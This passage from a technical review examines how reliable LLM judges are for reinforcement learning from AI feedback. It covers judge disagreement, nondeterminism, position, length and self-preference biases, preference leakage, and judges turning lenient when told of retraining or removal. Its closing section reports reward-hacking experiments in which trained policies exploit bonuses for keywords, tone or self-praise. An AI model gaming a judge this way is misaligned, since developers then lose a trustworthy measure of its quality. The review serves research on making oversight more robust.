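GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts as well as the panel members did, so some of its 8% disagreement with the panel may be difference of opinion rather than error. GPT-4o-mini was clearly worse on both tests. The panel members seem to agree with one another more closely than with the experts, which would happen if they shared some mistakes, but this comparison is rough because macro-F1 and percent agreement are different scales.

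A judge that does badly on one task may do well on another. In the *Judge's Verdict* tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 had a kappa of 0.780 with human graders, almost exactly the human level. Mahmoud and colleagues may have tested a different version. The tasks also differ. *Judge's Verdict* has the judge compare an answer with a supplied reference, which takes less knowledge and care than checking a long response against a list of separate criteria.

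### Rankings of whole systems

Studies that rank systems rather than single responses have reached different conclusions about how much the judge matters. In *Magis-Bench*, Pires, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models answer 74 questions from recent Brazilian examinations for judicial posts. Four leading models then graded the answers from 0 to 10 using the examiners' official rubrics. The four judges ranked the systems almost identically (Kendall's W of 0.984, and a tau of at least 0.897 between any two judges), but their scores differed more. The top system averaged 6.45 with GPT-5.1 as the judge and 7.43 with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which gave 19 of the 23 systems their highest score.

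*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested five judges on 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous responses and vote for the better one. Each judge decided every comparison in both response orders. Han and Kim then ranked the nine systems by the human votes and by each judge's verdicts. Before collecting the verdicts, they registered a prediction that the median tau between the judges' rankings and the human one would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.667.

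| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Tau with human ranking | Pairs ordered differently, of 36 | Same result in three repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 | 86.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 | 80.7% |

Pires and colleagues compared judges with each other, while Han and Kim compared them with people. The difference matters because judges can agree closely on a ranking that people would reject. How closely judges agree can also depend on the prompts. Ayyagari had four judges rank ten models by comparing each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. The tau between judges ranged from 0.42 to 0.87 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, and from 0.87 to 0.96 on AlpacaEval 2, a set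 of 805 instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a tau of 0.64 on Arena-Hard and 0.96 on AlpacaEval 2. Part of the difference between the two prompt sets may come from a length limit that cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, since judges may differ in how they treat unfinished text.

Even when judges agree on which system is better, they may disagree about how much better it is. Han, Cho and Bak (2026) used three judges to compare MindTailor, their method for writing emotional support messages, with other methods. All three preferred MindTailor in all 17 comparisons, but in one comparison its win rate was 62% with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 86% with GLM-4.5-Air.

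### Why the rankings agree in some studies

Excluding GPT-6 Luna raises the median tau in Han and Kim to 0.778, still below the predicted 0.8, so one poor judge explains only part of the result. Price does not explain it either, since two of the cheapest judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, came closest to the human ranking. Han and Kim point out that this makes the two judges' preferences more like those of Arena voters, not necessarily more correct. With only nine systems, randomly placed errors could have produced any of the five tau values, so the difference between 0.667 and 0.889 is weak evidence that one judge ranks systems better than another.

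A judge can often disagree with people and still rank systems well, because the ranking averages over many comparisons. Haiku's kappa with individual votes was only 0.266, but each pair of systems had about 120 comparisons, and errors that favour both systems equally cancel out. Many of the disagreements may also come from the voters. People had a clear preference in 23 pairs of systems, and samples of 25 verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite reliably reproduced that preference in 22 of them, compared with only 15 for samples of 25 human votes.

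On 16 of the same 23 pairs, averaging GPT-6 Luna's verdicts did not reliably reproduce the human preference at any sample size Han and Kim tried, up to 100. Averaging more verdicts shows a judge's own preference more clearly, which doesn't help if that preference differs from the human one or is close to neutral.

The gaps between systems seem to matter most in *Magis-Bench*, where average scores ranged from 1.82 to 6.97. Almost any competent judge can distinguish a system that averages 2 from one that averages 7, but the systems ranked 11th to 15th are harder to tell apart because their averages differ by only 0.17 points.

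| System | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 3.97 | 4.43 | 4.43 | 3.83 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 3.91 | 4.26 | 4.59 | 3.80 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 3.62 | 4.34 | 4.66 | 3.70 |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 3.65 | 4.39 | 4.49 | 3.70 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.48 | 4.21 | 4.60 | 3.74 |

Three of the four judges ranked Kimi-K2.5 first among these five systems, and the fourth, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, ranked it last. The average tau across the six pairs of judges is about −0.08, which means they agree no more than chance would predict. This somewhat overstates the problem, because systems with nearly equal averages are often the ones that judges disagree about. Still, a W of 0.984 over all 23 systems is little evidence that judges agree on the order of systems ranked next to each other.

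Ayyagari found a similar case with a single judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Llama-4-Maverick and Llama-3.3-70B win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% on AlpacaEval, and their order changed in four of ten runs with identical settings.

The rubrics may also have helped. The judges in *Magis-Bench* had an official list of the points an answer should contain, while those in the Arena study had only the request and two responses. A shared list leaves less room for differences in taste. None of these studies changed only the rubric, so the size of any effect is unknown.

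Agreement between judges is also weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. Han and Kim examined 2,351 comparisons in which Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all chose a winner. All three contradicted the human vote in 15.8% of them, compared with the 3.5% expected if each judge disagreed with the vote independently. The judges may share a bias, or the one person who voted may have made an unusual choice, but the data don't show which.

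### Responses from a single policy

In GRPO, all the responses in a group come from the same policy, so they usually differ less than the outputs of 23 models. Each response also gets a single reward, whereas a leaderboard score is an average over 74 questions. A group therefore resembles the five closely matched systems above more than it does a whole leaderboard, so a leaderboard's tau probably overstates how well two judges would agree when ranking the responses in a group.

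The criterion-level results of Mahmoud and colleagues are closer to training conditions because every response came from one policy. They count verdicts on individual criteria rather than orderings of responses, but the table uses them to estimate roughly how often the worse of two responses would get the higher reward. The calculation assumes 26 equally weighted criteria, which is about the average for their rubrics, and responses that meet about 30% of them. It also assumes that each judge makes independent errors at its medical error rates.

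| Judge | Responses one criterion apart | Responses four criteria apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 38% | 23% |

All three judges are unreliable when two responses are nearly equal, and the stronger judge's advantage grows as the difference between responses increases. The weakest assumption here is that the judge's errors are independent. A misread criterion doesn't change the ranking if the judge misreads it in the same way for every response in the group, because the error cancels. But if the judge misreads it only in responses with a certain style, the ranking is less reliable than the table suggests.

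Random mistakes mostly cancel over thousands of groups, so two judges could disagree about many individual pairs and still train similar policies. But if two judges agreed on 95% of pairs and the other 5% all involved the same feature, they could train different policies.

### Repeating the same call

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same input. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 39 models for German public administration, assesses each judge's stability separately from the agreement between judges. Developers usually try to make a judge stable by fixing the model version and setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always chooses its most probable next token. In principle, the same input should then produce the same verdict.

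Ayyagari tested this with four judges on one cloud platform. Each judge graded the same set of answers from ten models ten times. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, the flip rate is the chance that two runs give different verdicts on the same comparison. On MT-Bench, judges score each answer from 1 to 10, so the flip rate is the chance that the lead between two models changes from one run to another. The MT-Bench flip rates below cover only the first question of each conversation.

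| Judge | Arena-Hard flip rate | AlpacaEval flip rate | MT-Bench flip rate | Average MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% | 7.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% | 9.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not available | 14.71% | 7.64 |

The flips are concentrated in a small share of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in every run on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, slightly more often than an eight-to-two split over ten runs would produce. This disagreement rate was similar for all four judges, between 34% and 40%, so steady judges differ from unsteady ones mainly in the share of comparisons on which their verdicts change at all.

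Close calls are probably more common in training than on Arena-Hard, where most models differ clearly from the reference. A group of eight responses has 28 pairs. At a flip rate of 5%, the verdicts on one or two of those pairs would change between identical runs, but about 11 would change if every pair were a close call.

Switching to a different judge still changes the ranking more than rerunning the same one. Two Arena-Hard runs of the same judge had an average tau of 0.90 to 0.98, which means that at most about two of the 45 pairs in a ranking of ten models changed order. Between different judges, three to 13 pairs changed order. These ranges can overlap, because two runs of the noisiest judge had a tau of only 0.69, which is equivalent to about seven pairs changing order.

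Ayyagari also checked 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in every run with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, but only eight held in every run with every judge.

A judge can be consistent and still agree poorly with people. In Han and Kim's tests, Flash-Lite gave the same result in all three repeats of every comparison, but its kappa with human votes was only 0.302.

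### Why identical calls can differ

Above a temperature of zero, the software chooses each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so replies should vary. At zero, the choice is not random, and rounding is one likely source of the variation that remains.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the total. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and adding that to 256 gives 258. Software often adds numbers in a more precise format, which makes the differences much smaller but does not remove them.

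Servers process requests from many users in batches. The size of a batch can change how the software divides a long sum among a processor's cores, and therefore the order in which it adds the numbers. This has a tiny effect on the model's probabilities, but it can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Once one token in the judge's explanation changes, the judge generates the rest from different text and may reach a different verdict.

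Scores may also vary when the judge is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its internal networks. In some designs, each network accepts a limited number of tokens per batch, so another user's request can affect which networks process the judge's tokens. A provider may also send identical requests to different generations of hardware.

Ayyagari lists all three mechanisms as likely causes but could not test them, because the platform shows customers only the final output. The measured rates would also be too low if the provider sometimes returned a stored reply instead of running the model again. Stored replies could explain part of the 40-fold gap between Haiku and the Sonnet models, so the ranking of judges by stability may not hold on other platforms.

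### Lasting changes in the judge

Repeated calls do not reveal some differences in how a provider serves a model. Quantisation, for example, stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, such as 4 or 8 instead of 16, which saves memory and often speeds up the model. The rounding is the same on every call, so a quantised judge can give repeatable scores that differ from the original's. It is safer to treat it as a separate judge and measure its agreement with the original before using it.

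Provider routing can mix several versions of the judge in one training run. Many companies may host the same open model, each with its own quantisation, length limits and prompt formatting, and a routing service sends each request to whichever provider is available or cheapest. Suppose that eight equally good responses should each score 0.8, but one of two providers serves a version that grades 0.1 lower. If each provider grades four responses, the rewards are 0.8 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.05. GRPO then gives four responses an advantage of +1 and the other four −1, only because different providers graded them. The offset would cancel if one provider graded the whole group.

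The reasoning budget, which limits how many tokens a judge can use to reason before it replies, can also change verdicts. Ayyagari ran Gemini 2.5 Pro only at the 128-token minimum, to save time and money. A larger budget might make the verdicts steadier by letting the judge finish its reasoning, or less steady by producing longer text with more places to diverge. In the *SLMJURY* tests, a higher limit raised accuracy for some judges and lowered it for others, so a result at one budget may not hold at another.

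Changing the version of the judge model can have larger effects. As judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 ranked about five of the 45 pairs of models differently on Arena-Hard, and 4.6 gave MT-Bench scores that were 0.69 points lower on average. If a provider made such a change during training without announcing it, the average reward would drop and the policy would seem to have got worse. GRPO would cancel a uniform drop unless the change happened partway through scoring a group, but it would not cancel the changes in ranking.

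A dated version name protects against a planned upgrade better than a general name such as "latest", which a provider can point to a new model at any time. But the hardware and serving software can still change under a dated name, and the name works only while the provider offers that version. Ayyagari had also planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one was withdrawn from the platform during the study.

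## Biases in AI preference labels

A judge is biased when a feature that should not matter consistently shifts its verdicts in one direction. Deciding which features should not matter is often hard. A judge that picks the longer of two answers may be rewarding padding, or it may be rewarding a safety warning that the shorter answer lacks.

To control for quality, researchers can hold the content fixed and change one feature, as in the earlier tests that reversed a rating scale. They can also use pairs with a known correct answer, or give the same pairs to people or a second judge, so that any real difference in quality affects both sets of verdicts. Several of these tests date back to the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, in which Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of responses and padded answers with repeated material. Comparing a judge with human votes can miss biases that people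 share with it, because those biases look like agreement.

### Order of presentation

In pairwise judging, a judge may favour the first or second response because of its position. Han and Kim tested for this by showing judges all 4,000 of their Chatbot Arena comparisons in both orders. GPT-6 Luna gave the same result in both orders 78.5% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 83.0%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 85.8%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 87.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 89.4%.

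Luna gave the same result in all three repeats of a comparison only 80.7% of the time, so random variation probably explains some of the verdicts that changed after the swap. Flash-Lite always repeated its result, so nearly all of its 14.2% inconsistency must come from the swap itself.

A count of reversals also doesn't show which position the judge favours, or whether it favours either one overall. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeProfile* that two small judges, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, strongly favoured the second response. When asked which of two responses had more of a quality such as clarity, both models chose the second about 80% of the time, although each response appeared second in half of the calls. A judge that always took the second response in 60% of pairs and decided the rest on merit would produce the same figure.

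The usual correction for position bias is to judge both orders and either average the results, as Lee and colleagues did for their preference labels, or count a reversal as a tie. Both methods double the number of judge calls, and neither can recover a preference that the judge's verdicts don't contain. Han and Kim counted reversals as ties, which left between 11.6% and 22.1% of comparisons tied, and many of those ties reflect the judge's inability to choose rather than two equally good responses. Pointwise judging avoids position bias because it scores each response separately.

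### What sways different judges

To find out why judges disagree about which response is better, Cao and colleagues gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. Each judge chose the better response in each pair and, in separate calls, compared the two on 87 attributes, including correctness, empathy and verbosity. The researchers ran each attribute comparison with the responses in both orders and kept only the answers that stayed the same. They then fitted a logistic regression that predicts a judge's overall choice from its attribute comparisons. A large positive weight means the judge tends to choose the response with more of that attribute when the other attributes are equal.

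The table gives the three largest positive weights for six judges. All six fits use the same attribute comparisons, taken from the majority of judges, so the differences in weights come from the judges' overall choices.

| Judge | Largest weight | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Instruction adherence | Strategy quality | Correct final answer |
| Gemma-3-27B | Meeting constraints | Strategy quality | Empathy |
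| Kimi-K3 | Instruction adherence | Strategy quality | Correct final answer |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Strategy quality | Calibration | Robustness |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Calibration | Instruction adherence | Strategy quality |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Formatting | Empathy | Strategy quality |

The Mistral judge ran with an extra system prompt, which may have affected its result. In general, each judge's weights are quite stable. When Cao and colleagues split the data in half and fitted each judge separately on each half, the reliability of its weights was at least 0.91, while the average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61.

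Judges often described the responses similarly but chose different winners. In one pair of responses about home workouts, all 19 judges in the main analysis found response B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found response A more insightful, but eight preferred A overall and 11 preferred B. Across the collection, two judges that chose different winners agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. This suggests that many disagreements arise because judges prioritize different attributes, which is not always an error.

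That figure depends on discarding every answer that changed with the order. With a single reading of each attribute, agreement fell to 69.5%. Agreement was also lower on some of the most important attributes. Across all 21 judges, pairs that chose different winners agreed on which final answer was more correct only 66.0% of the time. Perhaps a judge that prefers a response overall is also more likely to rate it as correct.

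The weights show associations but don't prove that an attribute caused a choice. Detailed answers are usually longer, so the weight on detail may include some of the effect of length. The overall choices also came from a single presentation order, so position bias may have affected them.

### Length and formatting

Length bias means a judge gives extra text more credit than its content deserves. Formatting bias is the same error with headings, lists and bold type. The cleanest way to test for these biases is to add text without adding information, or to reformat an answer without changing its words, and check whether the grade rises.

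Cao and colleagues measured something looser, namely how often the response with more of an attribute matched the label in the dataset. These figures are medians across the 21 judges that made the attribute comparisons:

| Attribute | Response with more of it matched the label |
|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 78.8% |
| Calibration | 75.2% |
| Confidence | 65.2% |
| Formatting | 61.2% |
| Verbosity | 58.7% |
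| Hedging | 54.3% |
| Sycophancy | 51.8% |

The average for verbosity combines opposite results from different datasets. In Nectar, where an AI supplied the preferences, the more verbose response was labeled better 79% of the time. In PPE Best-of-K, whose labels come from benchmark criteria, it was labeled better only 27% of the time. A judge that consistently favored longer responses would therefore look accurate on Nectar and badly biased on PPE Best-of-K.

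About two thirds of the pairs in the collection have human labels, so the overall 58.7% suggests that human raters also choose longer answers somewhat more often than shorter ones. Part of that preference is surely reasonable, since longer answers can be more complete. But where it isn't, a judge with the same preference will still score well on agreement with humans, and training on human labels will reinforce it.

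Judges almost always agree on which response is longer. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more verbose in 96% of the comparisons that both had made consistently. But the weight they gave verbosity varied 3.6 times as much as estimation error alone would produce, so a length test on one judge provides little information about another.

Some benchmarks deliberately set style against quality. In the RM-Bench pairs that Cao and colleagues used, the preferred response is plain and the rejected one is longer and more heavily formatted. A judge that picks the rejected response is probably responding to style. But a judge can also score almost perfectly on these pairs by always choosing the plainer response. When the researchers fitted new attribute weights to the RM-Bench labels, several judges came close to that score. A fair test also needs pairs in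 which the longer response is better.

For leaderboards, a common correction for length bias is to estimate the effect of length with a regression, then predict each result as if both responses were equally long. For training labels, developers can choose pairs of similar length or subtract a penalty for each token. All of these methods can overcorrect. If the longer responses in a dataset contain more of what users need, removing the whole effect of length penalises useful detail.

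### From a tilt in the labels to a reward for length

A small length bias in pair labels can have a large effect on the trained policy. Suppose a judge compares pairs of equally good responses in which one is 100 words longer, and picks the longer one 55% of the time. Swapping the order of the responses doesn't remove the bias, because the longer response is just as long in either position. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these labels gives the longer response a reward about 0.20 higher, which is log(0.55/0.45).

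The policy that perfectly balances this reward against the KL penalty follows this rule:

new probability of a response = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / constant,

where β is the weight of the penalty, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model writes the short and the long version equally often. If β is 1, the trained policy writes the long version 55% of the time, which matches the tilt in the labels. If β is 0.1, the long version becomes about 7.4 times as probable as the short one, and the policy writes it 88% of the time. At 0.05 the share is 98%. DPO optimises the same objective, so in the ideal case it ends at the same policy.

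The reward model may also extend the preference for longer answers beyond its training data. If it adds 0.20 for every 100 words, 300 extra words add 0.60. A real improvement that leads the judge to prefer the improved answer in 60% of pairs adds only log(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41, so padding would raise the reward more than improving the answer. This can happen even if the original preference was reasonable. An extra 100 words may well improve a 50-word answer, but a reward model trained mostly on short answers may give the same reward for adding 100 words to an 800-word answer.

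A judge that scores responses directly during GRPO can produce the same result. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so when responses are otherwise equal, even a 0.01 bonus for length produces full-sized advantages.

### Text from related models

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own writing, and family preference is the same tendency toward models from the same developer. A judge's own answers may be better, so a high win rate for them does not by itself prove bias. Han and Kim used the human votes to control for this. For each provider, they took the comparisons in which exactly one system came from that provider, and subtracted the voters' average score for that provider's systems from the judge's average score for them. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

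| Judge | Anthropic systems | Google systems | OpenAI systems | Own provider minus the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.101 | +0.081 | −0.019 | +0.173 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.072 | +0.091 | +0.002 | +0.129 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.104 | +0.126 | +0.099 | −0.136 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.245 | −0.114 | −0.074 | −0.039 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.110 | +0.155 | +0.125 | +0.193 |

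The last column compares the judge's own provider with the average of four others. Those four include Mistral and Alibaba, whose systems every judge rated lower than the voters did. Three judges favoured their own provider, Haiku disfavoured its own, and Luna's result is too close to zero to show a bias in either direction.

Comparing different judges' scores for the same company's systems weakens the case that judges favour their own company's models. Google's Flash-Lite favoured Google's systems by 0.155, but Anthropic's Haiku also favoured them, by 0.126. Luna, an OpenAI model run with reasoning turned off, favoured Anthropic's systems more than any other judge did. Some of the apparent self-preference may be a preference for a certain kind of answer, shared by judges from several companies. The human votes can't settle this, because voters may undervalue correct but plain answers.

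Han and Kim had already taken the precaution of hiding the systems' names, so the judges must have been responding to the text. Developers can also combine several judges in a panel or choose one from another company, though that judge is not necessarily neutral. Luna, for example, favored Anthropic's systems.

In GRPO, all the responses in a group come from one policy, so a judge's bonus for a particular author raises every score equally and cancels when the group mean is subtracted. The bias can still affect training if the judge favours responses that read more like its own writing.

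### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a model that was trained on the judge's outputs. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines preference leakage as score inflation caused by the judge being related to the model that produced the training data. The two may be the same model or belong to the same family, or one may have been fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs. This matters for RLAIF because developers often fine-tune a policy on a strong model's answers before reinforcement learning, and may then use that same model as the judge.

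Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. These "student" models then answered questions from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama compared the students' answers in pairs.

To separate leakage from quality, the researchers compared two judges' ratings of the same pair of students. Suppose student A learned from judge A, and student B from judge B. Judge A gives student A a win rate of 60%, while judge B gives it only 40%. The average is 50%, and judge A's figure is 10 points, or 20%, above it. The preference leakage score is the mean of this percentage excess for the two judges, so if judge B favours its own student equally, the score is 20%. If one student is better, both judges give it a higher win rate,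 and the score stays close to zero unless the judges also disagree.

| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

For two equally good students, the largest of these scores corresponds to win rates of about 64% and 36%. All the large scores involve Gemini, but the score can't be used to determine which of two judges is responsible for the leakage. The other pair, GPT-4o and Llama, shows almost no leakage, possibly just because the two wrote in similar styles. The judges also date from 2024, so the scores may differ for newer ones.

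Leakage increased with the share of the student's training data that came from the related model, and was strongest in the smallest students. The opposite usually happens when test questions leak into training data, where larger models memorise more. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up repeated surface features such as format. They found that the effect was greatest on subjective questions, where a judge has less to check an answer against.

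Choosing a judge with no connection to the training data would correct for this, but a connection through another model's outputs can be impossible to rule out because most models' developers don't publish their training data. If every response in a GRPO group receives the same bonus for the inherited style, the bonus cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. It need not cancel when comparing finished policies, so a policy fine-tuned on GPT-4o's answers may look better than it is when GPT-4o grades it.

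### Agreement and confident tone

A judge may favour the response that agrees with an opinion the user states in the prompt, which is a form of sycophancy. A controlled test keeps both responses fixed and changes only the stated opinion. If the judge's choice on a factual question changes to match the opinion, the opinion caused the change. The equivalent test for confident tone compares two responses that state the same facts, one assertively and one with hedges.

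The *JudgeProfile* data offer only indirect evidence on either bias. The more sycophantic response matched the dataset's label 51.8% of the time, hardly more than chance, and the judges gave a consistent answer about sycophancy on only 14% of pairs. Sycophancy had the ninth-largest weight of the 87 attributes by absolute value, so it is related to the judges' choices, but the ranking doesn't show whether they reward or penalise it.

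The link with confidence is stronger, with the more confident response matching the label 65.2% of the time. This could be a bias or a sensible inference, since a writer who knows the answer has good reason to sound sure. The response with more hedging also matched the label slightly more than half the time. The two results are compatible because a long answer can contain both more assertions and more qualifications than a short one.

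Calibration, the match between how sure a response sounds and how sure it should be, is the better standard. It had the largest weight of any attribute for six of the 19 judges, five of them Qwen models. But a judge can assess calibration only if it can check whether the claims are true. Otherwise, it may have little to use except tone. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was better calibrated only about 63% of the time.

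Developers can reduce both problems by giving the judge something to check the response against, such as a reference answer or a rubric that states the correct dose. They can also remove the user's opinion from the judge's prompt, unless the opinion is part of the task, as when a user asks for help defending a position in an essay.

### Telling the judge what depends on its verdict

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge becomes more lenient when its prompt states the consequences of its verdicts. Three open-weight judges labelled the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four system prompts. The first described the judge only as a helpful assistant. Each of the others added one consequence, which was that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently removed from use, or that high-scoring models would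 reach millions of users.

Most of the responses answered prompts from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 showed the largest shift on these benchmarks when it judged ambiguous but harmful responses to HarmBench prompts. It labelled 33.1% of them unsafe with the neutral prompt and 23.3% when it was told that high scores would lead to wide deployment. Gupta and colleagues had expected that message to make judges stricter.

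The usual effect is much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points towards leniency on the two safety benchmarks, but averaging the results in their appendix gives only 0.3 to 2.6 points. Across the 72 combinations of judge, message, benchmark and type of response, judges became more lenient in 46, became stricter in 16 and did not change in ten. On WildGuard, the deployment message made DeepSeek-R1 slightly stricter on all four types of response. The 9.8-point drop is the most extreme of these 72 results, each based on about 150 responses, so chance probably exaggerates it. On the remaining responses, to MT-Bench questions, some shifts were larger, in both directions, but each was based on 80 responses or fewer.

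The cause is also uncertain. The neutral prompt didn't mention an evaluation, so the three messages introduced both an evaluation and its consequences. A control that described a safety evaluation without consequences would separate their effects. Leniency can also reduce errors. Under each of the three messages, Qwen2.5-72B wrongly flagged 7.3% of the safe HarmBench responses, down from 10.0%.

Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in 4,560 judgments for signs that it had noticed the consequences, and found none. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the bias. But their search terms included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which should occasionally appear in ordinary discussion of harmful requests, so the search was quite likely faulty if it found no matches.

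Leaving the consequences of grading out of the judge's prompt takes no extra work and removes the direct cue, although a model might still infer from the format that it is grading for training. In GRPO, a score shift that was equal for every response would cancel out. But the shifts on HarmBench were generally largest for ambiguous responses, so they could change the score gap between an ambiguous response and a clearly safe one, and sometimes their order.

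### Retraining or reweighting the judge

Most of these corrections change the prompt or the data around the judge, but Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, changed the judge itself. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on judgments with explicit rubrics. They then used DPO on pairs of judgments about responses with altered order, length or formatting, to keep such changes from affecting its verdict. In a third stage, they rewarded it for giving compatible verdicts in pointwise and pairwise judging.

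Agreement with human labels on the PandaLM test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. A version without the debiasing stage reached 75.7%, so most of the gain does not depend on that stage. Yang and colleagues don't report how often the judge reverses its verdict when the answers are swapped or how strongly it favours longer answers, so how much those biases fell is unknown. The preferred judgments in the DPO stage came from a stronger teacher model, and any bias in that model could pass to the new judge.

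Cao and colleagues left their judges unchanged and learned new weights for the attribute comparisons from each dataset's labels. Average agreement with the labels on unseen pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. In a smaller test, 256 labels per dataset were enough to improve all four judges. This method lets people see and adjust a judge's priorities, but it learns whatever preferences are in the labels, so it could easily learn to favour verbose answers if fitted to Nectar.

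Neither team trained a policy with its corrected judge. Yang and colleagues did find that scoring two answers separately and comparing them directly gave the same result 65.5% of the time with their corrected judge, up from 60.6% with the starting model. A developer who switched formats would therefore still get a conflicting verdict on about a third of pairs.

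## How a policy comes to exploit a judge's errors

A judge's mistake changes the policy only if the policy writes a response that triggers the mistake, the judge gives that response more reward than it deserves, and the update makes similar responses more likely. For example, a judge that accepts random symbols as a correct answer does no harm if the policy never writes random symbols. When all three conditions hold, the next batch contains more of these responses, and the cycle repeats. A pattern that begins in one response out of a hundred can end up in nearly all of them.

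For this reason, the kind of error tends to matter more than the error rate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one of them, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a standard test, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Egashira and colleagues instead rewarded wrong arithmetic answers that contained a particular word. When the word was the name of a programming language, the trained policy solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. With a polite opening word, it levelled off at 64.3%, and it did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how often the policy initially used the word, multiplied by the advantage the word brought.

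### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

In these terms, reward hacking means that the average bias term rises during training while average true quality stays level or falls. In an ordinary training run, only the sum of the two is visible.

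To see the terms separately, Wang and colleagues added their own bias to the reward. One judge graded each response against its rubric, and a second added 0.5 to the reward if the response had a single chosen feature. The feature was a set of particular words, a fixed format, a tone of blessing and good wishes, or praise of the response itself. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on HealthBench or on instruction-following tasks. They used the first judge's grade as the measure of true quality. That judge has biases too, but in a small check its grades differed from human grades by an average of only 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

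By the study's definition, exploitation began when the bonus made up a large enough part of the average reward and the feature was common among the top-scoring responses. Since the bonus is 0.5, an average gap of 0.10 between the two rewards means that 20% of responses earned the bonus. The policy exploited the feature in six of the eight combinations of task and feature.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio | Test score after training |
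|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Instructions | Words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

Without the bonus, training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 and the score on IFBench, an instruction-following test, from 31.7 to 33.3. Every policy in the table did worse, though two of the HealthBench policies still finished slightly above their starting score. A policy can therefore learn something useful and exploit the judge in the same run.

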